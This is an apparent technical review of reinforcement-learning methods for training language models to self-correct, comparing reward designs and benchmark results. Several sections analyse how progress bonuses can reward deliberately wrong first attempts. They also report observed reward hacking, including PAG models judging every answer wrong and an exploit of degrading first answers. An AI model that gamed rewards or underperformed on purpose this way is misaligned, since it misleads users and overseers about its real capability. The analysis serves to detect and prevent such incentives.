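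A test of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, motivated this approach. In chains with 41 to 45 episodes, accuracy did not rise steadily with each episode and sometimes fell. Stopping the model earlier and taking a majority vote over several quick answers often worked better.

The constant-term argument applies here too. The reasoning before an episode comes from an earlier version of the model, so the chance of success at that point is a fixed number, and subtracting it has no effect, on average, on how the model writes the episode. The remaining term in SCoRe's bonus repeats the outcome of the second attempt, which is already in the outcome reward. The progress reward adds information because it measures the model's chances of success at points where ordinary training gives no reward. It can also reward an episode that finds no answer but rules out a bad approach, while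 SCoRe requires the second attempt to be better.

Qu and colleagues come close to stating the derivation when they describe their training procedure. The model produces several continuations of one partial chain of reasoning. Half answer immediately, and half think further. They write that normalizing the rewards across this set implicitly computes the progress bonus. The quick answers show how well the model would do without more thought, and the longer ones earn a positive advantage only if they beat the group's average, so the subtraction in the formula becomes an ordinary baseline.

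They compared this method, MRT, with GRPO on outcome rewards alone. The averages cover five mathematics benchmarks, with 20 samples per problem.

| Starting model | Before | GRPO | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 54.5% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9% | 46.0% | 47.1% |

Qu and colleagues accurately describe this as two to three times the improvement from GRPO, but the differences are about one point. Both starting models had already been trained with reinforcement learning or on the output of a model that had, so there was less to gain. MRT also needed about a third fewer tokens than GRPO for the same accuracy. Simply penalizing length was not a safe way to save tokens, since it lowered average accuracy on DeepScaleR to 50.8%.

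## How a reward for improvement can favor a worse first attempt

SCoRe's progress bonus rewards improvement from a model's first attempt to its second. The model can increase the bonus by improving its second attempt or by worsening its first. Similarly, a student graded on how much an essay improves on its draft may plant mistakes in the draft. Whether training teaches a model to worsen its first attempt depends on how much of the second attempt's reward also counts toward the first.

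### What the first attempt earns

With discount factor γ, the first attempt's return is its own outcome reward plus γ times everything the second attempt earns, including the bonus:

$$G_1=r_1+\gamma\big[r_2+\alpha(r_2-r_1)\big]=(1-\gamma\alpha)\,r_1+\gamma(1+\alpha)\,r_2$$

A correct first answer earns a reward of 1 but lowers the later bonus by α, and a fraction γ of that loss counts against the first attempt. If γα is greater than 1, a model that is certain to answer correctly on its second attempt earns γα − 1 more by getting the first one wrong.

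The table shows the first attempt's return under three settings:

| First attempt | Second attempt | γ = 0, any α | γ = 0.8, α = 1 | γ = 1, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 1.6 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 0.2 | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With SCoRe's α of 10 and no discounting between turns (γ = 1), a model whose second attempt is certain to be correct earns 9 more points if its first attempt is wrong than if it is right. With the same α, any γ above 0.1 favors a wrong first attempt.

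The model does not have to be sure of its second answer either. Let *g* be its chance of repairing a mistake on a problem it could have solved at once, and suppose that it never spoils a right answer. Failing first pays if

$$g>\frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma(1+\alpha)}$$

For α = 10 and γ = 1, the threshold is 2/11, or about 18%. A model that can solve the problem would probably repair such a mistake much more often. Deliberate failure here means that training has made wrong first answers more likely on problems the model can solve, whether or not the model intends or plans them.

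The untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash shows that a model needs little foresight to learn to make worse first attempts. With α = 10 and γ = 1, its correct first attempts would earn an average of −1.30, because the model spoils 30% of them and the penalty for each is large. Its wrong first attempts would earn an average of +1.07. Policy-gradient training would therefore start by making wrong first attempts more likely, even though the model rarely corrects them. These averages combine easy and hard problems, so the comparison could be different for a particular problem.

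A model that always copies its first answer receives a reward of 2 when that answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the reward favors a correct first answer. The reward can favor a wrong first answer only when the model changes its answers. A model that has learned to correct itself is therefore at greater risk of learning to give wrong first answers than one whose behavior has collapsed into copying.

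### What SCoRe gives up by setting gamma to zero

SCoRe avoids this incentive because its γ is 0, so the 11 points for a correction go only to the second attempt. Updates to the second attempt still affect the first through the shared parameters, but they do not push the model toward wrong first answers.

Setting γ = 0 provides this protection, but it also gives the model no credit for a first attempt that helps the second. A first attempt that sets out its steps clearly, for example, may be easier to check and repair. Passing some of the second attempt's reward back to the first would encourage the model to write such attempts.

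Kumar and colleagues tried this in ordinary two-attempt training, with γ = 0.8 and α = 1, to see whether credit across turns and a bonus would together produce self-correction. The model still collapsed into leaving its answers unchanged. This is unsurprising given the returns in the table, because two right answers earn the most and the bonus does not change whether copying or revising earns more on the second attempt.

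The experiment did not test the incentive to fail first, because γα was only 0.8. With those settings, a wrong first answer could earn more reward only if the model were at least 12.5 percentage points more likely to be right after a wrong answer than after a right one. Testing the incentive would require γα above 1, for example γ = 0.8 with the usual α of 10.

Even at γ = 0, the incentive for a worse first attempt can return if trainers choose checkpoints by the total reward for both attempts, including the bonus, because that total equals the first attempt's return at γ = 1. The trainers would tend to keep checkpoints with weaker first attempts, even though no update would teach the model to fail.

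### The payment that the bonus leaves out

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to add rewards for progress without changing which behavior is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. One of their examples of a badly designed reward was an agent rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, because it earned a reward each time it approached the goal and lost nothing when it rode away.

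Their solution, *potential-based shaping*, assigns a number Φ, called the potential, to every state the learner can be in. The extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

A learner gains a state's potential as reward when it enters the state and loses it when it leaves. Over a complete episode, these gains and losses cancel, except for the potential at the start, which no action can change. The extra reward therefore doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it may still help the learner find a good one sooner.

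For two attempts, a natural potential is α if the current answer is right and 0 if it is wrong or does not exist yet. Moving from no answer to a first answer then pays γαr₁, and moving on to the second answer takes αr₁ away. From the first attempt's point of view, the two amounts cancel exactly:

$$\gamma\alpha r_1-\gamma\,(\alpha r_1)=0$$

SCoRe's bonus subtracts αr₁ but omits the earlier reward that would offset it. A model that gets the first answer wrong therefore avoids the deduction and loses only the ordinary reward of 1.

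The bonus also keeps αr₂ at the end, so the second attempt counts 11 times as much as it would without the bonus. Strict potential-based shaping would set the final potential to zero and leave the objective unchanged. The αr₂ term doesn't create an incentive to fail the first attempt, since it depends only on the second answer.

Paying αr₁ for the first attempt as well removes the incentive:

$$G_1=\big[1+\alpha(1-\gamma)\big]r_1+\gamma(1+\alpha)\,r_2$$

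The coefficient of r₁ is now at least 1 for every γ between 0 and 1. With α = 10 and γ = 1, two right answers earn 12, and a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11.

But the correction no longer earns more than being right from the start, and Kumar and colleagues added the bonus to make it earn more. If the first attempt receives full credit for the total reward, any total that favors wrong-then-right over right-then-right gives a model that is sure of its second answer a reason to get the first one wrong. SCoRe's total does favor the correction, but with γ = 0 the first attempt is never trained on that total.

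The progress reward in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* is based on how much each episode of reasoning changes the chance of success, starting with the first. A first episode that lowers this chance therefore loses as much reward as a later episode could gain by restoring it.

ReflexiCoder's reward can favor a worse first attempt. In the simplest case, with one reflection, a repaired failure scores 1.24 more than a program that was right throughout, and the failed first program receives the same score as its repair. A model that never broke a correct program would therefore earn more on average by failing first if it had more than about a 59% chance of repairing the failure. Han and colleagues' penalties for revision narrowly avoid this problem, since a repaired mistake earns 0.9 and an unrevised right answer earns 1.0.

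### Two ways that PAG's rewards backfired

PAG provides the closest documented case of a reward that favors bad first answers, although the progress bonus did not cause it. Each answer receives a reward of 1 if it is correct, and the verdict that determines whether the model revises receives 1 if it is accurate. Normally, no reward passes back to an earlier turn.

In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues removed the reward for the first answer and instead credited that answer with the reward for the model's verdict on it. The model soon judged its answers "wrong" almost every time. They explain that the model could give an arbitrary first answer, call it wrong and earn the reward for an accurate verdict. A real attempt at the problem would earn less whenever the model misjudged it. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B judged its own answers accurately only 30.3% of the time, so making the answer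 obviously bad was an easy way to make the verdict reliable.

Final accuracy still rose normally, because the model then revised its bad first answer. Trainers who tracked only final accuracy would have missed the problem. Jiang and colleagues write that the share of wrong answers the model recognized as wrong fell to zero, which is impossible if the model judges every answer wrong. They probably meant the share of right answers it recognized as right.

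MM-ReCoder's training shows that leaving the first attempt unrewarded does not always make it worse. In the full-trajectory stage, first programs earned no reward of their own, yet they scored only 2.3 points below the second ones. A good first program is a useful starting point for the second. In the PAG experiment, the model also had to judge its first answer, and a bad answer was easier to judge.

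In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues kept all the rewards but let those from later turns count toward earlier ones. The model again called every answer wrong. To see why, suppose later rewards count in full, and the model always says "wrong" and then repeats its first answer. If that answer was right, the model gets 0 for the verdict and 1 for the repeated answer, and if it was wrong, the reverse. The total is 1 either way, and the progress bonus is zero because the answer didn't change.

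When the model calls its answer "correct", the exchange ends, and it receives a reward of 1 only if the answer is right. A model unsure of its answer therefore does better by calling it wrong, and any successful repair adds to its reward. Jiang and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing the intended task. Restoring a separate reward for each turn kept the model's verdicts on its answers informative.

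A third experiment failed in the opposite direction. It rewarded only the last output, which was either a verdict or a second answer, and the model called every answer correct and stopped revising. The model earned a reward for saying "correct" whenever its first answer was right, but for saying "wrong" only if its second answer was right. This is the same choice between copying and revising that leads to collapse in ordinary two-attempt training. First answers kept improving on the training problems, but final accuracy became identical to first-answer accuracy.

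### An exploit without published figures

Abbasloo and Cheng report the exploit most directly. They train a model to answer a question, argue against its own answer, judge that objection and answer again. They warn that because the model is rewarded for correcting a flawed first answer, it could make that answer worse so that there is always something to correct. They add that the exploit "is real and has been observed in this codebase".

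They give no figures for it and do not say which model or version of the reward produced it. The remark is good evidence that the problem can occur in practice, but it doesn't show how often or how severely.

The published reward seems to give the model little reason to make a worse first attempt. A right first answer earns 1, correctly judging the objection earns 0.4, and a right final answer earns 1. The reward for a right final answer doubles if both the first answer and the objection's answer were wrong, because the model must then find a correct answer itself. Training treats the first and final answers as one sequence, so the first answer shares the credit for everything that follows.

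If the model rules accurately and ends with a right answer, the totals are:

| First answer | Objection's answer | Total with the reward for the first answer | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Either | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.4 | 2.4 |

A wrong first answer can at best earn the same total reward as a right one, and only if the objection's answer is also wrong. Without the reward for the first answer, a wrong first answer would in that case earn a full point more than a right one. Doubling the reward for hard corrections is therefore safe here only because a right first answer still earns its own full reward.

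In the first of three checks on their final models, Abbasloo and Cheng found that first-answer accuracy had not fallen. Across nine benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's average rose from 53.3% to 55.6%, compared with 54.1% after training for accuracy alone. Gemma-2 9B's average rose from 27.0% to 36.9%, compared with 37.0% with accuracy-only training. They rightly treat this check as a control rather than a result, because first answers improved in all their training runs.

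The check rules out widespread sabotage, but the model could deliberately fail a few problems. Its average would still rise if it learned to solve many new problems while failing some that it used to solve.

The second check was whether the model simply adopted the objection's answer, which would be another way to appear to correct itself. When training included the exchange but rewarded only the first answer, the final answer matched the objection's answer at a rate of 0.693. The rate fell to between 0.393 and 0.419 when training rewarded accurate rulings. Without the ruling in the reward, it was 0.705, which suggests that rewarding accurate rulings caused the drop.

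The third check counted answers in an unreadable format. These made up less than 2% of first and final answers in every training run, except for first answers from the paper's own version of SCoRe on Gemma-2 9B, where the rate was 4.8% to 5.4%. Formatting errors may therefore explain part of that model's low first-answer accuracy. Training is unlikely to have taught the model to get first answers wrong on purpose, because these runs also passed no credit between turns.

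### Telling sabotage from an ordinary cost

A lower first-attempt score is not enough to show that a model fails on purpose. SCoRe reached 60.0% on its first attempts at the MATH problems, compared with 61.8% after training on single answers. That difference of 9 problems out of 500 is well within the chance variation between two such runs. If the difference is real, it has simpler explanations. Stage I limits how much first attempts improve, training has to improve performance on two tasks instead of one, and the choice of checkpoint may favor a larger improvement between attempts.

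On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, Kumar and colleagues found that SCoRe's first-attempt accuracy was 52.4%, compared with 53.7% for the original model. Its second-attempt accuracy was 64.6%, compared with 56.7%. An incentive to fail the first attempt would produce this pattern of a weaker start and a large improvement. But the first-attempt drop amounts to two problems, the model was trained on a different benchmark, and SCoRe's first attempts received no credit for the later success.

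SCoRe does not consistently lower first-attempt accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues trained three open models with their own version of it, each model's first-attempt accuracy on MATH was within 0.4 points of its accuracy after single-answer training.

Other figures from SCoRe are also evidence against widespread sabotage. First-attempt accuracy on MATH rose by 7.4 points during training, and the trained model corrected only 14.5% of its wrong answers. That share should be much higher if the model were planting mistakes it knew how to correct. The totals don't rule out a few cases, however, since 9 of the model's 29 corrections could have been of planted mistakes.

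A more direct test would use problems that the original model solved reliably. If the trained model often got these wrong on its first attempt and then corrected them, deliberate failure would be a plausible explanation. That explanation would be more convincing if the pattern appeared only in training runs where γα was greater than 1. None of the experiments with SCoRe, PAG or self-generated objections includes this comparison, so no one has yet measured how often a progress bonus leads to deliberate failure.

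In SCoRe's protocol, the model's input during its first attempt does not indicate whether a second will follow. If the model learned to fail on the first attempt, it would also fail for users who ask only once, and ordinary single-answer tests would show the drop in performance.

### Tying the reward to the first attempt

*MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward designed to keep first attempts strong. Its models write GPU kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. A model can make up to three attempts, and after a failed one it receives error messages from a system that compiles and tests its code. Correcting code with this feedback is easier than intrinsic self-correction, but the trainers still have to decide how much to reward a later success.

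They argue that rewarding only the final or best program would encourage weaker first programs and too much reliance on feedback. Their alternative, PrimeEcho, combines the first program's score with the best score from any attempt:

$$R=w\,s_1+(1-w)\max_k s_k+b_{\text{early}}$$

The weight *w* is 0.75 in their experiments. The last term adds a reward for succeeding on the first attempt, or a smaller reward for succeeding on the second.

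A program that fails to compile scores −1, and a correct one scores 1 plus a possible reward for speed. Without the rewards for speed and early success, a correct first program earns 1, a failure followed by a correct program earns 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.5, and three failures earn −1. Repair is still rewarded, but much less than getting the program right the first time. For the same best score, a better first program raises the total as long as *w*, the weight on the first program's score, is above zero.

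Rewarding only the best attempt is less dangerous than SCoRe's bonus with credit across turns. If *w* were zero and there were no early-success reward, an immediate success and a failure corrected later would both earn 1. The model would have little incentive to succeed on its first attempt, but it would not earn more by failing first. Cheng and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem in describing this as an incentive for weaker first attempts.

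PrimeEcho also updates the model only on the first program. Later attempts affect the first program's reward, but training does not directly make good repairs more likely. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the model learns about correcting errors, and they train error correction separately. When all eight programs for a task fail, they store one with its error message and later include both in a new prompt. The update covers the model's whole response to that prompt, but the failed program is fixed input and gets no credit for a successful repair.

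They tested the 27-billion-parameter model on KernelBench, a set of 250 programming tasks, with eight samples per task:

| Training | At least one sample correct | Average share of samples correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 84.8% | 79.4% |
| Full method | 93.2% | 88.6% |
| Without PrimeEcho | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| Without stored failures | 88.6% | 83.2% |

Removing PrimeEcho lowered the average by 5.1 points, and the model solved 12 fewer tasks at least once. This is evidence that the reward helps preserve the quality of single answers, but it does not measure deliberate failure. The model without PrimeEcho was still better than before reinforcement learning. Part of that improvement came from an earlier stage that trained only single attempts, so the comparison does not show whether the later multi-turn stage made first programs worse or improved them less. Scores from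 just before that stage would show which happened.

The full method's training curves show the direction of change more clearly. The average number of attempts per task fell steadily as the reward rose, so the model increasingly succeeded early. A model learning to fail first would have needed more attempts. On the harder tasks, further attempts with feedback still raised accuracy considerably, even though PrimeEcho had not trained them directly.

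## Changing when and against what the model revises

SCoRe's progress bonus and MusaCoder's PrimeEcho both change how much an attempt earns. Other methods mainly change which answers the model revises and what it knows about them beforehand. The condition under which revising earns more than copying shows why this can prevent collapse:

$$(1-a)f>a\,s$$

Here *f* and *s* are again the fix and spoil rates, but *a* is now the share of right answers among those the model revises. Under SCoRe, the model revises every answer, so *a* is first-attempt accuracy and rises as training succeeds. If the model revises only answers that are probably wrong, *a* is much lower. If it revises only wrong answers, *a* is zero, and revising raises accuracy whenever *f* is above zero.

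### Answer, judge, then revise

PAG, short for "Policy as Generative Verifier", uses one model both to solve problems and to judge the solutions. Jiang and colleagues train it on exchanges with up to three steps:

1. The model answers the problem.
2. It receives a fixed instruction to check the solution step by step and to end with "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong".
3. If the verdict is "correct", the exchange ends and the first answer stands. If the verdict is "wrong", the model writes a second answer.

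In one of their examples, the model has to find the remainder when 129³⁴ + 96³⁸ is divided by 11. It first miscalculates a power of 8 and answers 6. During the check, it recalculates the powers, finds remainders of 4 and 5, and adds them to get the correct answer, 9. The check is effectively a second attempt, and the revision only has to repeat its result.

A check of this kind can also repeat a mistake. In another example, the model writes in its solution that 80 is not a two-digit number and repeats the claim in its check. The mistake happened not to affect the answer.

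During training, each answer and each verdict earns its own reward, and the second answer also earns the progress bonus, which made little difference.

Jiang and colleagues normalize advantages separately for the two roles. An advantage measures how much better an output did than expected, and PPO usually shifts and scales all the advantages in a batch so that they average zero. Suppose verdicts are improving quickly and mostly do better than expected, while answers mostly do slightly worse. With a shared average, training would make most verdicts more likely and most answers less likely, including some answers that did better than expected. Separate averages compare answers only with other answers and verdicts only with other verdicts.

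### What happens when the model always revises

In one ablation, the model always wrote a second answer, even when it judged the first one correct. Its answer change ratio fell quickly, as in plain two-attempt training, and its final accuracy was lower than with the full method. A version that judged its answers but never revised them also did worse than the full method.

The verdicts of the finished model help explain the difference. After PAG training, Qwen2.5-1.5B accepted 91.2% of its right answers on the MATH problems and rejected 65.8% of its wrong ones. Combined with its first-attempt accuracy of 62.2%, these rates give the following split:

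| Verdict | Share of all problems | First answer actually right |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 70% | 81% |
| "Wrong" | 30% | 18% |

If this model revised every answer, revision would beat copying only if its fix rate exceeded 1.6 times its spoil rate. Among the answers it rejects, the fix rate needs to exceed only 0.22 times the spoil rate. Copying those rejected answers would be right 18% of the time, while the model's final accuracy implies that its revisions were right about 28% of the time.

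In the always-revise version, a model with these verdicts would make 70% of its second attempts after judging its answer correct, when keeping the answer is usually best. Some of the fall in the answer change ratio was therefore sensible, but the lower final accuracy suggests that the model also lost useful revisions. The same parameters produce all second attempts, so a model that learns to copy its answer in these cases can start copying in the others too. Selective revision removes these cases from second-attempt training.

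Selection could also move the collapse from the revision to the verdict, since calling every answer correct has the same effect as always copying the first answer. The separate reward for accurate verdicts discourages this. When 62.2% of first answers are correct, a model that accepts them all gives an accurate verdict 62.2% of the time, compared with 81.7% for the trained model. This deterrent weakens as first answers improve, because at 95% accuracy a model that accepts them all gives an accurate verdict 95% of the time.

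The verdicts also have to become useful before selection can help. The untrained model correctly identified 52.9% of its right answers and only 4.4% of its wrong ones. If all its verdicts had been usable, these scores would mean that it rejected right answers much more often than wrong ones. Missing or badly formatted verdicts are a more likely explanation, so part of the later improvement may come from learning the format.

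A model trained only to judge newly generated answers learned to judge almost as well as one trained with full PAG, scoring 78.1 against 78.5 on a separate benchmark of mathematical verdicts. A model trained to judge a fixed collection of answers scored 72.0. Training models to revise did not reliably teach them to judge. After SCoRe training, verdict accuracy on the MATH problems fell to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B but rose from 47.5% to 62.5% for Qwen2.5-7B.

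### What selection does to the answer change ratio

Jiang and colleagues cite PAG's higher answer change ratio as evidence that it prevents collapse. But retrying only some problems could raise this ratio even if the model changes no more answers. Suppose a model changes its answer on 15 of 100 problems. If it attempts all 100 twice, the ratio is 15%. If it accepts 70 of its first answers and retries only the other 30, changing the same 15, the ratio is 50% when the accepted answers are not counted.

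Their definition does not specify how to count a problem that never gets a second answer. If accepted answers count as unchanged, the objection does not apply. Otherwise, the curves for PAG and for methods that always revise measure different things, and a fair comparison would require dividing by all problems or reporting fix and spoil rates.

Two other results suggest that the benefit is more than a change of denominator. PAG's final accuracy was 65.2%, higher than the 64.5% that plain training reached even with three attempts. Jiang and colleagues also removed the verdict step from the trained model and had it revise every answer. As the number of attempts grew to eight, its accuracy approached that of the full method, so the model could still revise usefully without first selecting which answers to revise. Neither result shows how many answers the model repaired.

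### Learning the loop from examples first

*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loop of answering, judging and revising, but teaches it by imitation before reinforcement learning begins. It uses 3,000 to 4,600 examples per model, each with up to four attempts and a verdict after every attempt. The model itself produces the wrong attempts, but it is not trained to imitate them.

They also try to avoid checks that just solve the problem again. For the question "27 increased by twice a number is 39", a good check of the answer 6 substitutes it into the statement and confirms that 27 + 12 = 39. This kind of check is less likely to repeat the original mistake.

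Ma and colleagues then compare two rewards. One depends only on whether the last answer is right and applies to the whole response. The other scores every answer and every verdict separately. The table shows how often the models fixed wrong first answers and spoiled right ones:

| Model | Training | Fix rate | Spoil rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Examples only | 20.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | Examples, then reward for each step | 22.2% | 5.4% |
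| Qwen2-7B | Examples, then reward for last answer | 19.6% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Examples only | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Examples, then reward for each step | 12.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Examples, then reward for last answer | 13.6% | 1.0% |

Reinforcement learning made both models less likely to change right answers to wrong ones. It roughly doubled the rate at which Qwen2.5-Math-7B corrected its mistakes but barely changed that rate for Qwen2-7B, so the claim that it significantly improves error correction holds only for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

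Rewarding only the last answer did not cause collapse here, although a similar reward in PAG made the model accept every answer. After this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rejected 70.1% of its wrong answers, up from 66.8%. The examples may explain the difference, because the model could already judge its answers and a KL penalty kept it close to that starting point. PAG had neither this starting point nor the penalty. After reinforcement learning, the model averaged about 1.0 attempts on the easiest MATH problems and 2.1 on the hardest, so its revisions had not become a fixed routine like ReflexiCoder's.

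Zhang found that choosing case by case between the first answer and the revision preserved useful corrections and avoided harmful ones in some settings, but in others it was better to always keep the first answer or always accept the revision. The model's ability also matters. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that trains on successful revisions made with the help of the model's own feedback. With this method, a 12-billion-parameter model did nearly as well as in a comparison setting with perfect feedback, but a 1-billion-parameter model did worse than when it used its verdicts without revising.

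### Telling the model to try again

Another approach removes the need for the model to judge its own answer. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested this by telling five models whether their first answer was right, without revealing the right answer. All five were more accurate than with ordinary self-review, with gains ranging from 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 for GPT-4o. Even with perfect error detection, the models' ability to correct mistakes was limited and varied between them.

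During reinforcement learning, trainers can check each answer against the reference and ask for another attempt only if the answer is wrong. Copying the previous answer then never earns the reward for a right answer.

The need for such training is clearest in models trained on single answers. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* found that when such a model failed a problem five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time in about 70% of cases. After single-answer training, the share of unique answers fell most in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 38.0% to 15.4%.

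The team behind this work relates repetition to entropy. If *q*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* and *H* is the entropy of these probabilities, two independent attempts give the same answer with probability

$$\sum_y q(y)^2\;\ge\;e^{-H}$$

A model that gives one particular wrong answer 90% of the time will repeat itself at least 81% of the time if it ignores the feedback, even without copying its earlier answer. But the 70% figure could also come from copying, because the earlier answers were in the model's input. Removing them and counting the repeats again would separate the two causes.

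In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with one to five attempts per problem. The prompt includes the number of attempts left, and after a mistake the model gets a message that its answer was wrong and that it should try alternatives. A correct answer on any attempt earns 1. Failure earns −0.5, or −1 if the format is also wrong. Because early and late successes earn the same reward, there is no incentive to fail first, but also little incentive to be careful while attempts remain.

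A second attempt raised the model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 45.6% to 52.5%. When the same model was trained on single answers, a second attempt raised its accuracy from 42.3% to 43.2%. The first version therefore corrected about 13% of its mistakes, and the second under 2%. Two further attempts raised the first version's accuracy to only 53.8%.

Chung and colleagues also report slightly better first answers, 45.4% compared with 43.5%, but the evidence for this is weak. The gain comes entirely from two small competitions, where the model solved about two more problems out of 30 and four more out of 40. It was 2.0 points worse on the 500 MATH problems and 3.6 points worse on the larger OlympiadBench.

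The "try again" method, called Unary Feedback as Observation (UFO), uses an even barer message and a reward that favors early success:

$$R=\gamma^{t}-\lambda\left(1-\frac{E}{T}\right)$$

The first term applies if the model succeeds on attempt *t*. In the main comparison γ was 0.5, so success earns 0.5 on the first attempt and 0.25 on the second, which removes any incentive to fail deliberately. Compared with a constant reward, this reduced the number of attempts by about 10% without lowering the success rate. The second term penalizes repetition, where *E* is the number of different answers and *T* is the number of attempts. It encourages the model to change its answer but not necessarily to improve it, since five different wrong answers incur no penalty. The share of non-repeated answers rose from 80% to over 90% during training.

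These are the shares of mathematics problems that each model solved within five attempts:

| Model | Before training | Trained on single answers | Trained with "try again" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.9% | 74.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.3% | 79.7% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.4% | 85.1% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3% | 53.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.8% | 86.7% | 92.2% |

The gains over single-answer training range from 5.5 to 10.9 points, somewhat below the "up to 14%" in the paper's abstract. The team describes the single-answer baseline as making five independent attempts, which makes the comparison demanding because the baseline also benefits from having five chances. Training with ten attempts brought no significant gain over five.

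### Why a revealed error makes the task easier

Both methods solve an easier problem than intrinsic self-correction. The model does not have to decide whether to revise, and it cannot change a right answer to a wrong one because the exchange ends as soon as it gives a right answer.

Knowing that an answer is wrong also helps a model that cannot locate its mistake, because the model can rule out that answer without reviewing its reasoning. Suppose it gives one wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right answer with probability 0.2. If it avoids the rejected answer and the relative probabilities of the others stay the same, its chance of being right next time rises from 20% to 0.2/0.4, or 50%.

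The effect is clearest on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, a model that never repeated a rejected option would reach 100% by its fourth attempt. Qwen2.5-3B reached 85.2% in five attempts after "try again" training, compared with 66.8% after single-answer training. The increase may come more from better elimination than from better knowledge, and the remaining failures suggest that the model still repeated rejected options.

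The UFO team also tested blank messages in place of "try again". Peak success was over 8% higher with the explicit message. Even a blank message signals a mistake in this setup, because the model gets another turn only after a wrong answer.

Neither kind of training gives the model practice in keeping a correct answer. The model has learned that "try again" always follows an error, so it might abandon a correct answer when a user says this. Success rates within five attempts cannot measure this risk.

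### Practicing on stored mistakes

*ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues) also tells the model that it was wrong, but separates the correction from the original exchange. For most steps, the model learns from single answers with GRPO. The trainers sample 12 answers per problem, keep problems that the model solves between 33% and 66% of the time, and store the wrong answers in an *error pool*. Every fifth step, the model practices correcting answers from this pool.

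The correction prompt contains the problem, a stored wrong solution, and a statement that the model failed. The model writes an analysis of the error and then a corrected solution. The reward is 1 if the corrected answer is right, but the update changes only the probabilities of the analysis. Li and colleagues want the model to learn which kinds of analysis lead to successful corrections rather than the answers to particular problems. An analysis can already contain the right answer, however, so the separation is imperfect.

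They measured average single-answer accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. DAPO is a refinement of GRPO.

| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 74.6% |
| GRPO | 62.5% | 76.4% |
| DAPO | 63.6% | 76.7% |
| ScRPO | 64.8% | 77.8% |
| ScRPO without the difficulty filter | 63.7% | 76.6% |
| ScRPO with updates to the whole response | 63.4% | 76.1% |

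Correction practice seems to help the model solve problems on the first attempt, though by little more than a point over DAPO. The choice of which tokens to update matters as much as the practice, since the 7B model did slightly worse than with ordinary GRPO when the update covered the whole response.

Because every stored answer is wrong, copying it always earns zero reward, so the model can no longer do as well by copying as by revising. However, it can still ignore the stored solution and solve the problem from scratch, which earns the same reward as finding and fixing the mistake.

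Seeing the old solution may even make a problem harder for the model to solve. The 1.5B model corrected 8.4% of the mistakes in the error pool at the start and 19.0% at its peak, while the 7B model corrected 15.2% and 31.9%. Yet the filter had selected problems that the model solved at least a third of the time without seeing a wrong solution. Two factors could explain part of the gap: the pool favors the harder of these problems, because they produce more wrong answers, and some responses may have broken the required format. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the wrong solution made the model more likely to repeat the mistake. A comparison with fresh attempts at the same problems would settle this.

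### Hiding whether the stored answer was right

*Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents CIPO, a method that stays closer to intrinsic self-correction. It also replays the model's own attempts, but it includes correct ones, and the prompt describes each attempt as a candidate solution of unknown correctness, so the model has to determine what to keep. The attempts come from the preceding training step, so they match the model's current mistakes. CIPO never applies the reward for a correction to the original attempt.

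Copying a replayed attempt earns a reward here when the attempt is correct, and the trainers control how often that happens. Correct attempts make up 30% of replayed attempts at first, and the share can later vary between 20% and 80%. At 30%, revising earns more reward than copying if the rate at which the model fixes wrong attempts is more than 0.43 times the rate at which it spoils correct ones. If the model starts to spoil too many correct attempts, the training program replays more correct attempts.

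A right revision earns 1. A wrong revision earns 0 if the first attempt was wrong and −1 if it was right. Unlike SCoRe's bonus, this scheme makes the difference in reward between a right and a wrong revision twice as large when the first attempt was right.

The table shows Qwen3-4B's average single-answer accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8% |
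| GRPO | 59.8% |
| GRPO with twice as many answers per problem | 61.1% |
| CIPO | 64.4% |
| CIPO replaying only attempts from before training | 60.5% |
| CIPO with equal shares of right and wrong attempts | 60.2% |
| CIPO without the extra penalty for spoiling | 57.4% |
| CIPO without preference for medium difficulty | 61.0% |

Replaying old attempts instead of using fresh ones removed most of CIPO's advantage, which supports the case for on-policy training. Removing the penalty for changing right answers to wrong ones caused the largest loss and left the model less accurate than ordinary GRPO.

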